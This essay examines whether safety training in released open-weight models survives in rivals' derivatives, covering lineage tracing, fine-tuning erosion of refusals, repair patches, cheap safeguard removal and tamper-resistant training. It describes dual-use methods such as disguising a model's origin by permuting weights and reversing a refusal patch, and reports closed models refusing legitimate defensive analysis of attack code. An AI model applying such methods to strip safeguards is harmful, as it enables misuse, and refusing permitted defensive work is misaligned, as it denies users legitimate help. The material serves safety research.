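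Safety is not among the main reasons given in any of these accounts. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That is too strong a description of Airbnb, which runs its Qwen models on American servers, greatly reducing the risk of sending customers' data to China. Companies do care about data security, but whether a model refuses dangerous requests or accepts correction seems to matter much less to them when they choose a starting model. However, none of these sources is a systematic survey of developers.

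Refusals can drive users to other models. The AI Wire reports that after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models. The models' safeguards made them refuse, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The staff had a legitimate defensive purpose, and a military program would meet such refusals far more often.

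This indifference mostly helps the proposal. A rival that chooses on quality, cost and licence will accept a safety-trained model if it is the best option on those grounds, so the releasing state need not persuade anyone to value safety. But the safety training must leave the model almost as useful to the user. That could be easier with dispositions such as honesty than with refusals, because operators also want an honest assistant for ordinary reasons.

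### How to establish which model another came from

Most statistics on derivatives, including Lambert and Brand's, rely on what developers declare in Hugging Face's "base_model" field. The site links each model to the parent named there, forming a family tree. This works well for hobbyists and researchers who have no reason to hide which model they built on, but it misses models whose developers leave the field blank.

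When both sets of weights are public, outsiders can compare them directly. Two models that started from different random numbers have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike, whereas fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. One simple test takes the same matrix from both models, with entries $a_i$ and $b_i$, and computes the cosine similarity

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

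The result is close to 1 for a lightly fine-tuned derivative. For unrelated matrices with entries centred on zero, the positive and negative products in the sum nearly cancel, leaving a value of around $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ entries. That is about 0.0002 for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, so a high score is very unlikely to occur by chance.

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test. Reordering the network's internal units, along with their connections, moves millions of weights without changing the model's answers. Long further training or a new architecture also makes the match less clear. Investigators then use cruder statistics that survive these changes but are easier to dispute.

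Huawei published its Pangu Pro MoE model in mid-2025, and within days an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that the company had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each type of attention matrix at each layer. It then compared how these values varied across layers in the two models and reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shuffling a model's units to disguise a copy doesn't change these standard deviations, so the test should still work on a copy disguised that way. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had copied parts of the smaller model to form a larger one and then continued training.

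Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not trained Pangu on top of another company's model and that it had used some open-source code in accordance with the licences. Pangu's developers also argued that the method gave high scores to other pairs of models that nobody suspected of being related. This objection is serious because HonestAGI had reduced billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per type of matrix, and models with similar designs and training methods could show similar patterns from layer to layer without sharing any weights. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then accused a Huawei team of secretly building on Qwen, but offered no proof that outsiders could check. The correlation justified asking questions, but it can't establish copying by itself. Versions of Pangu saved early in its training would be much better evidence, because they would show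 whether the model had started from random numbers.

Tracing a model's origin through its declared lineage requires the developer to disclose that lineage, and comparing weights requires the developer to release them. Anysphere did not initially disclose Composer 2's origin and did not release its weights, but an outsider could still identify the model it was built on because Composer 2 was a public product. People who can query a model can look for patterns in its answers that suggest its origin. This evidence is ambiguous, however, because a model trained by distillation picks up another model's patterns without sharing its weights.

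A secret military derivative would leave even less evidence. One unit could download the released model once, perhaps from a mirror site, and copy it by hand to a network with no internet connection. The releasing state might see one more download among millions. Without spies or a leak, it would have no model page, weights or system to examine, so it could not tell whether the rival had adopted its model, let alone how much of the safety training remained.

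## What ordinary further training does to inherited safety

Public derivatives of safety-trained models give some idea of what would happen to safety in a secret military derivative, which outsiders cannot examine. Developers have fine-tuned these models for harmless purposes, such as writing code or chatting in Russian, and researchers have compared some of the derivatives with the original models. Refusals usually weakened but rarely disappeared, and most of the developers did not intend to weaken them. A few derivatives became safer than the originals.

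### Why safety fades when nobody intends it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, describe the aim as finding the weights with the lowest average loss on the chosen dataset. For a dataset of $N$ examples, that means minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

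where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f_{\theta}$ is the model with those weights, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the desired output and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. If the dataset contains only radar reports, nothing in this expression refers to safety. Training can alter any weight that the refusals depend on, as long as the model gets better at radar reports.

Suppose the developer also kept track of a safety loss, $L_{\text{safe}}$, which rises when the model complies with requests it should refuse. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the safety loss changes by approximately

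$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \nabla L_{\text{safe}} \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta.$$

For small changes in the weights, the first term dominates. It is the dot product of the weight change and the gradient of the safety loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. One step of training on the task changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_{\text{task}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the first term becomes $-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}$. Safety improves if the two gradients point in similar directions and gets worse if they point in opposite ones. If the task is unrelated to safety, this term should be close to zero, because unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

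The second term explains why safety can still suffer. $H$ describes the curvature of the safety loss, or how steeply it rises on either side of its lowest point. Safety training leaves the model near such a point, where the gradient is small and a move in almost any direction raises the loss by an amount that grows with the square of the distance moved. This is a simplification, since developers balance safety against helpfulness and never reach the exact minimum, but it shows how training on an unrelated task can make a model less safe.

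Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether fine-tuning small Llama and Qwen models had moved their weights along each starting model's refusal direction, the average difference in its internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts. The overlap between the weight changes and this direction was about 0.022, roughly what a random direction would give, so the training had hardly moved the weights along it. Yet many of the fine-tuned models answered harmful requests differently from their starting models.

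Refusals are also easy to disturb because safety training changes so little of what a model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), compared safety-trained models with their base models and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product:

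$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Safety training makes a response much more likely to open with words such as "I cannot", but it leaves the probabilities of most later tokens, given the text before them, roughly unchanged. Even a base model tends to keep refusing if its response starts with a refusal, and a safety-trained model that has begun to comply tends to keep complying. Fine-tuning can therefore undo much of the safety training by shifting the probabilities of the first few tokens.

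Training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If developers train a model on several thousand examples of sorting news articles by topic, and every correct output is only the topic, the model learns to start its replies with an answer. That habit competes with the habit of starting with a refusal.

The amount of damage depends partly on how similar the new data are to the data from the original safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-Tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that guardrails weakened more when the two datasets were more similar, as measured by the model's internal representations of them. This could be a problem for a military program, because safety training typically includes questions about weapons and computer intrusion, which the model learns to refuse, while a military dataset might pair similar questions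 with straightforward answers. Training on radar signals or aircraft maintenance records would probably do less harm.

### DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.3

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the Llama derivative that a PLA laboratory probably planned to use, is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the proposal. DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on R1's outputs. The company wanted a model that reasoned well, and there is no sign that it meant to change Llama's refusals.

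In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same harmful requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the responses. The safety rate is the percentage of responses that gave no help with the request or, in the phishing test, of conversations in which the model never attempted the deception.

| Test | What the model had to decline | Cases | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek's derivative | Share kept |
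|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | Requests that break regulations or company policies | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 87% |
| MITRE | Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 82% |
| Code interpreter | Running malicious code | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 61% |
| Phishing | Deceiving a simulated victim over several messages | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

The derivative was less safe on all four tests. The drops on the code interpreter test and on AirBench, which has thousands of prompts, are far too large to be chance. The MITRE result is less certain because a five-point difference can easily arise by chance with 377 prompts. The phishing test could hardly show a drop, since Llama itself had behaved safely in only eight of 200 conversations.

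Llama's own scores suggest that a safety-trained model may have only modest safety to pass on. OpenAI's closed o3-mini model scored 70.1% on AirBench and 95.0% on phishing, so a state with better safety methods could give its rivals a safer model to build on.

The derivative also did worse than its teacher, R1, on two of the tests. R1 scored 51.6% on AirBench and 49.6% on the code interpreter test, so the derivative scored below both models it drew on. The refusals it inherited from its starting model had weakened, and R1's outputs had not adequately replaced them.

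A plausible explanation is that DeepSeek's fine-tuning replaced the opening of every response. If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, Llama's refusals would have been in that opening. R1 and the models distilled from it write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues observed that these models usually refuse only if their reasoning has first identified a danger, whereas a conventional model refuses immediately. They did not test this explanation, though they also suspect that fine-tuning damaged Llama's safety by accident.

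Other results were mixed. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, worked on Llama 82.1% of the time and on the derivative 74.6% of the time. The derivative's reasoning sometimes identified the disguised request as harmful. Prompt injections, which hide instructions in the text a model is processing, succeeded more often on the derivative (39.0%) than on Llama (25.1%). Within AirBench, the derivative was more than 20 points worse on security risks and 11 points better on hateful content. When both models gave unsafe answers, the derivative's tended to be more useful to the person asking because it was more capable.

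Results in Chinese were also mixed. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, found that the derivative recognised risky content in 82.6% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 87.4% for Llama. But it refused risky questions slightly more often than Llama (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave harmful answers less often (3.5% against 6.9%). DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 training examples included many in Chinese, which may have helped a Llama model previously trained on comparatively little Chinese.

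The China Unicom team also tested five smaller models distilled from R1 and listed an instruct model as the starting point for each, but according to DeepSeek's documentation, all five started from base models. Only the 70-billion-parameter pair therefore compares a derivative with the safety-trained model it came from.

The comparison shows that a capable Chinese developer, working for its own purposes, kept much of an American model's measured safety but lost a substantial part of it in at least one area that matters to a military. A single pair of models can't show which part of DeepSeek's training caused the loss. Testing that would require fine-tuning Llama on a similar amount of data without R1's reasoning, or with reasoning from a safer model.

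### The audit of public fine-tunes

One model from one company could be unusual, so broader surveys are useful. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, published an audit of public fine-tunes in 2026. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models from Hugging Face, filtered them by how well their developers had documented them, and picked a small, varied sample by hand. Their main set consists of derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with smaller groups built on models of 8 and 27 billion weights. Their safety score averages five tests of harmful requests and runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means no attempt to get harmful help succeeded.

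The Llama 3.2 1B group is the most useful because it includes Meta's base model as well as its instruct model. The instruct model scored 55.8 and the base model 17.47 points less, or about 38.3. A base model scores above zero without any safety training, probably because it often rambles or misses the point and so fails to give useful help. A derivative can't be said to have inherited that part of the score from Meta's safety work. What there is to inherit is the gap of 17.47 points, which suggests a stricter way to calculate retention:

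$$R = \frac{S_{\text{derivative}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{instruct}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

Retention, $R$, is 1 for a derivative that matches the instruct model and 0 for one that has fallen back to the base model's level. The share lost, $1-R$, is the number of points lost divided by the 17.47-point gap between those two models. For example, Instruct-v2-FC, which its developers trained to call software functions, scored 5.65 points lower than the instruct model, so it lost $5.65/17.47 = 32\%$ of the gap and retained 68%.

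| Derivative | Purpose of the training | Weight difference from instruct model | Safety points lost | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | 18.3% | 14.16 | 81% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 1.3% | 5.65 | 32% |
| code-instruct | Writing code | 18.3% | 3.05 | 17% |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | 3.8% | 1.98 | 11% |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | 3.4% | 1.92 | 11% |
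| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | 0.9% | 1.09 | 6% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Russian and general instructions | 2.4% | −6.19 | −35% |

Han and Takahashi give the average loss for this group as 4.9 points, or 28% of the gap. They count the base model as one of the eight derivatives because they also wanted to test their repair method on it. But Meta made the instruct model from the base model, so the base model never had the safety that this average counts as lost. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

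Two of the remaining seven, Aegis and code-instruct, don't belong in the average either, because they evidently started from the base model and moved only slightly away from it. The third column shows how much each derivative's weights differ from the instruct model's in one layer, as a percentage of the instruct model's weights. The difference is 18.3% for these two, exactly the same as for the base model, and at most 3.8% for the others. The page for *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO* describes fine-tuning the base model on 500 examples, and *llama 3.2 1b code instruct* (2025) also lists the base model as its starting point.

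The five derivatives that actually started from the instruct model lost an average of 0.9 points, or 5% of the gap. This average is so favorable to the proposal largely because one of the five, Vikhr, became safer. The other four lost 15% of the gap on average, but their individual losses ranged from 6% to 32%, and with so few models the range is more informative than the average.

The safety score may also be too blunt to detect real losses. Abliterated lost only 11% of the gap even though its developer had deliberately removed its refusals, so the score could easily miss accidental damage. One likely reason for the small loss is that Han and Takahashi gave every model an introductory instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which a derivative might follow even if its own tendency to refuse had weakened. The score can also rise without safety training. Code-instruct scored about 14 points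 higher than its base model after training only on code.

The judging was also noisy. Three language models voted on each response, and all three agreed on only 22% of a large sample. Some of the five tests had little more than a hundred scored prompts, so losses of one or two points may not be real. On a separate set of tests about help with cyberattacks, the same five derivatives became safer by an average of 5.6 points, although the model had begun to explain the attack in some of the responses that counted as refusals.

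The other groups varied at least as much. Among the Qwen3 1.7B derivatives, one trained for competitive programming lost 13.5 points and one trained for tool use gained 18.5, leaving the average almost unchanged. A coding derivative of Llama 3.1 8B lost 13.3 points from a starting score of 64.6. Han and Takahashi did not test base models for these groups, so retention can't be calculated for them. They also selected their models for variety and included some that developers had made unsafe on purpose, so their averages don't estimate what happens to a typical derivative.

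Aegis may be the most instructive case for the proposal. Its developer trained it on a safety dataset to make it safer, yet it ended up 14 points below the instruct model that Meta had published alongside the base version. A state that wanted its model's refusals to spread would therefore do better to withhold the base model.

### Larger losses under harder tests

Behrouzi and colleagues found clearer safety losses with a more demanding test. They studied ten public derivatives, each built from a different safety-trained model with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They gave the derivatives and their starting models the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts. On average, the starting models gave unsafe answers to 44.5% of the prompts and the derivatives to 53.8%. Nine of the ten derivatives were easier to attack than their starting models.

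The size of the change varied greatly. The attack success rate rose by 2.8 points for a financial reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 25.7% to 58.0% for a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini trained on Chinese reasoning and science. Only Vikhr improved, with its rate falling from 40.5% to 32.1%. That improvement is probably real, because Vikhr also came out safer in Han and Takahashi's audit, which used different prompts and judges. Further training can occasionally add safety, presumably when the new data include careful answers or refusals.

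The training histories of public derivatives are unknown, so researchers may compare a model with the wrong parent, which would invalidate the comparison. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, avoided this problem by doing the fine-tuning themselves. They trained each of five instruct models separately on four harmless tasks, using 9,000 examples per run: sorting news by topic, deciding whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

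This is the best evidence that harmless training causes the loss, because nothing else had changed. The size of the loss also depended heavily on the starting model. With the same four tasks, attack success rose by about 13 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 11 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.5 points for Llama 3 8B, but by only half a point for GLM-4 9B, a Chinese model. Training on yes-or-no questions even made Llama slightly safer. A releasing state could therefore test candidate models this way and publish one whose refusals held up, although good results with four simple tasks would not guarantee good results with a rival's data.

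The direction of the change is more reliable than the absolute rates. The automatic judge in the SafeGene experiments rated about 43% of attacks on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B as successful. A second judge, given a sample of 2,400 responses, counted 80 successes, or 3%. Both judges' ratings showed that fine-tuning had made the model less safe, but they suggest very different levels of danger.

Expressed as safety rates, the SafeGene figures fall from 67.8% to 60.1%, so the derivatives kept 89% of their starting models' scores. The ten public derivatives kept 83%, and DeepSeek's Llama kept between 61% and 87% on the three tests where its starting model had a substantial score. These ratios don't subtract a base model's score, and doing so would lower retention in each case if the base model scored above zero. On average, ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave most of a model's measured refusals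 in place, but a particular derivative can lose a third or more, and neither the releasing state nor the rival can tell in advance which will.

A serious rival program would probably train its model more than once. The SafeGene experiments used one round of training on one simple task, but a military laboratory might train on language data, then technical documents, then feedback from officers. If each round preserved 85% of the remaining safety, four rounds would leave about half. This isn't a forecast, since later rounds might do less damage than the first, but it shows why a figure near 90% may not hold for a heavily modified system.

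All of these tests measure refusals, not the dispositions that matter most to the race argument. Dispositions formed in pretraining could be more or less durable than refusals.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

Some researchers consider this erosion a fairly minor problem because developers can repair it with little effort. Their methods rely on a derivative keeping its starting model's basic structure, which lets a researcher work out once where the starting model encodes safety and then use that knowledge on many derivatives.

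Han and Takahashi's method uses the refusal direction. If $v$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ is one of the derivative's weight matrices, the patch adds

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W).$$

The expression in brackets is the part of the layer's output that points along $v$, and the patch strengthens it by a factor that $\lambda$ controls. This tends to make the derivative model refuse more readily, without any further training. Finding the direction for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics chip.

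The patch raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the group had supposedly lost. But the patched models also refused more harmless requests, and three of them got worse overall. In the group with 27 billion weights, the safety score rose by 5.6 points while the score on harmless requests fell by 7.6. The Llama group's gain disappears if the scores come from either of the two smaller judging models alone.

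NeST, a method developed by Behrouzi and colleagues, requires some training but gets much stronger results. They identified the artificial neurons in a starting model whose activity best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, and grouped those that responded alike. They then trained one shared adjustment for each group on a balanced set of 20,000 harmful and harmless examples, leaving all other weights unchanged. This meant training an average of 0.4 million numbers in models with billions of weights. Reusing the same groups of neurons in the ten public derivatives cut the attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%, compared with 44.5% for the starting models. Attacks of a different kind might succeed more often, because the test prompts, though disguised, came from the same collection as the harmful training prompts.

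Wang and colleagues built a reusable safety add-on for fine-tuned models. They weakened a copy of a safe model, trained a small adapter to restore its safety, and attached the most useful parts of that adapter to the fine-tuned models. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 28.4%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, while task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The adapter works only on models with a matching architecture. Its strength in each layer must also be adjusted for every derivative, using a few safety examples that the derivative's developer must supply.

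The Chinese company China Unicom has already carried out a repair of this sort. After testing the R1 models, its team fine-tuned all seven, including DeepSeek's version of Llama, on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. The models recognised risky content 10.7 points more often on average and refused risky questions 18.4 points more often. Their reasoning did not suffer noticeably, and China Unicom published the results. A developer in a rival state may therefore restore safety on its own initiative. However, China Unicom restored safety as it understood the term. Its tests covered discrimination, "violation of values" and commercial offences, which only partly overlap with what an American developer would have chosen.

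The downstream developer has to apply all of these repairs, whereas part of the proposal's appeal was that a rival would get safety without having to decide anything. Behrouzi and colleagues assume that the person defending the model is its provider or deployer, someone with access to the weights who wants it to be safer. A state that has released a model has no access to the weights of a rival's derivative. It could publish a ready-made patch with the model, which would reduce the rival's work to a few minutes, but the rival would still have to attach the patch, check for unwanted refusals and repeat the process after later rounds of training.

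A civilian company with a reputation to protect might well make the small effort to apply the patch, but a military unit that finds refusals a nuisance has little reason to. Publishing the patch could even help that unit. Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the patch's sign can weaken refusals.

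## Deliberate removal of safety training, and attempts to prevent it

A developer can remove a model's refusals quickly and very cheaply. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of public text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make removal "sufficiently onerous". The difficulty depends on both the defense and who is trying to remove it.

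### What removal costs

The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a leading model from the Chinese company Zhipu, takes "a few thousand dollars in compute". American government testers rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly a hundred thousand times as much as removing its safeguards.

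GLM-5.3 was poorly guarded to begin with, however. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Anthropic also has an advantage that open-weight developers lack, because it runs Claude on its own servers and can filter requests and answers there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch such filters off, as Casper and colleagues note, so a state that releases weights can rely only on the safety it has trained into them.

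Better safety training doesn't seem to make removal much harder. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more willing, specific and convincing. They tried 40 settings of each kind of tampering on each model, or 360 runs per model. For each model, they reported the most harmful result among runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They needed this limit because tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is useful for very little. One altered version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

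Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defense, each model's highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90, whether it was a Llama model with substantial safety training or a Mistral or Qwen model whose safety training is undocumented. In smaller experiments on bigger models, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant. Harmless further training, which made up two of the nine kinds of tampering, also raised the scores, though by less.

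Starting from an instruct model instead of a base model made little difference either. Tampered instruct versions of Qwen3 were usually somewhat less harmful than tampered base versions. With Llama 3, the instruct versions were usually somewhat more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers once they had stopped refusing. Withholding the base model would hardly slow down a developer who is trying to remove refusals, though it may help refusals spread among developers who aren't.

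### More capable models have more to hide

Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what this means for models of different sizes. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability, $E$, by multiplying two numbers:

$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{stripped}} - E_{\text{released}}.$$

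Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related subjects, and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the difference between the model with its safeguards removed and the version its developer released.

Researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the released models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while those with safeguards removed answered up to 95%. A model's effective capability is its accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If the smallest and largest models both answered 95%, their effective capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81, while most released models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. Removing safeguards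 therefore adds more effective capability to larger models, and the same was true of Qwen2.5 models. These figures probably understate the trend, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, which puts the largest model 60 points above guessing and the smallest only 30.

Deliberate removal of safety training is a problem for the proposal because the capable models that rivals want also have the most dangerous knowledge, which they would otherwise refuse to share. Developers' own safety tests can miss this problem. Dombrowski and colleagues found that developers typically test only the version with its safeguards intact, which shows how the model behaves for ordinary users but not what it can do for someone who has altered it. A state considering a release would need to test the model with its safeguards removed.

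Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek used as a starting model, was an exception. Even as released, it answered many more dangerous requests than the other Llama models, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

The measure may overstate the danger, because its multiple-choice questions are themselves harmless and a model might handle a real request for help with a weapon less well than a quiz. Some methods of removing safety training also made the models worse at answering harmless questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less and another method did almost no damage. A determined developer would presumably pick the least damaging method.

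All of this work used eight Nvidia H100 chips, with the largest model compressed. The PLA laboratory that planned to work with "DeepSeek-70B" asked for sixteen.

### How tamper-resistant training works

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. The best-known early attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The idea is to simulate tampering before release and adjust the weights until the tampering no longer works.

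The developer begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats a cycle several hundred times. In each cycle, a simulated tamperer fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to bring back the dangerous behavior. The developer measures how far the tamperer got and changes the original weights, not the copy's, in the direction that would have left the tampered copy safer. Each cycle also includes training on ordinary text so that the model stays useful. Formally, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

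$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

In the first term, $\mathcal{A}$ is the collection of simulated tamperers and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that one of them produces. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is a loss that is high when the tampered model is dangerous, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the tamperers. This term trains the model to stay safe after somebody has moved its weights away from $\theta$, which is harder than making it safe at $\theta$, as an ordinary safeguard does.

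The second term protects general ability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \big\lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly in harmless text $x$. The other part penalises any difference between the model's internal activity on that text, $h_{\theta}(x)$, and that of the model before tamper-resistance training, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$. Without these two penalties, the developer could satisfy the objective's first term by filling the model with random numbers, which would prevent misuse but also make the model useless. The two multipliers, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$, set how much general ability the developer will give up for tamper resistance.

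Calculating exactly how each original weight affects a copy after 64 more steps of training would take a great deal of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead approximated the tamperer's changes as a fixed shift, $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \Delta$, so that they could apply a correction calculated for the copy directly to the original.

The results depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When the team tried the obvious option, maximizing the tamperer's own training loss, the model learned to disrupt the tamperer's first few steps, but the tamperer then recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by training the tampered copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually obstructed the simulated tamperer from beginning to end.

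A protected version of Llama 3 8B Instruct was then tested against up to 26 tampering attacks, most of which trained the model for around 500 steps. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defense | Best other method, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | Points TAR cost on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 |
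| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 11.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.5 |

The model protected with TAR stayed close to guessing on the restricted subjects, but it lost an average of 10.6 points on everything else. TAR protected refusals much less well. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals are probably harder to protect because a tamperer only has to change how the model begins its answers, whereas restoring knowledge means teaching it many facts.

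### How the defenses fared in 2026

Hossain and colleagues tested TAR and similar defenses under conditions that the defenses' developers had not chosen. They first tested five protected versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct published by other teams. After tampering, the TAR version had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, at 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But even before tampering, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A rival choosing a starting model for its quality would not pick the TAR version.

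They then applied seven defenses to each of three models, making 21 protected models. None of the defenses withstood the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing among the test's ten options per question, and the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. TAR lowered average harmfulness on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models.

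Which defense did best therefore depends partly on how "best" is defined. In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as the leading defense. Their later, fuller paper does not repeat that claim or list Triplet by name, though Triplet is apparently the method it calls CRL. CRL tries to disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers. It kept Llama's general ability intact and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model, but it made practically no difference against malicious tampering. TAR did best on worst-case harmfulness and CRL did best among the defenses that left the model worth using, but neither would stop a developer who wanted to remove the refusals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning also remain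 brittle under kinds of tampering that take fewer resources.

Defenses worked better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one kind of tampering to 64 training steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the data, and tuned two defenses to resist it. One, Booster, reduced harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The other, a version of TAR, reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the researchers lifted the limits, all three protected models scored at least 0.82.

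These tests covered refusals. Safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start appear to be sturdier.

### The effort a state could make

Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that the best result in tests by outside teams is several hundred. Either figure is tiny by the standards of a national program. Even at a million tokens per step, which is high for experiments of this kind, 500 steps would use 500 million tokens. That is about 1/11,000 of the 5.5 trillion tokens on which the Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3, and it would cost around $200 at the prices behind the institute's cost estimate.

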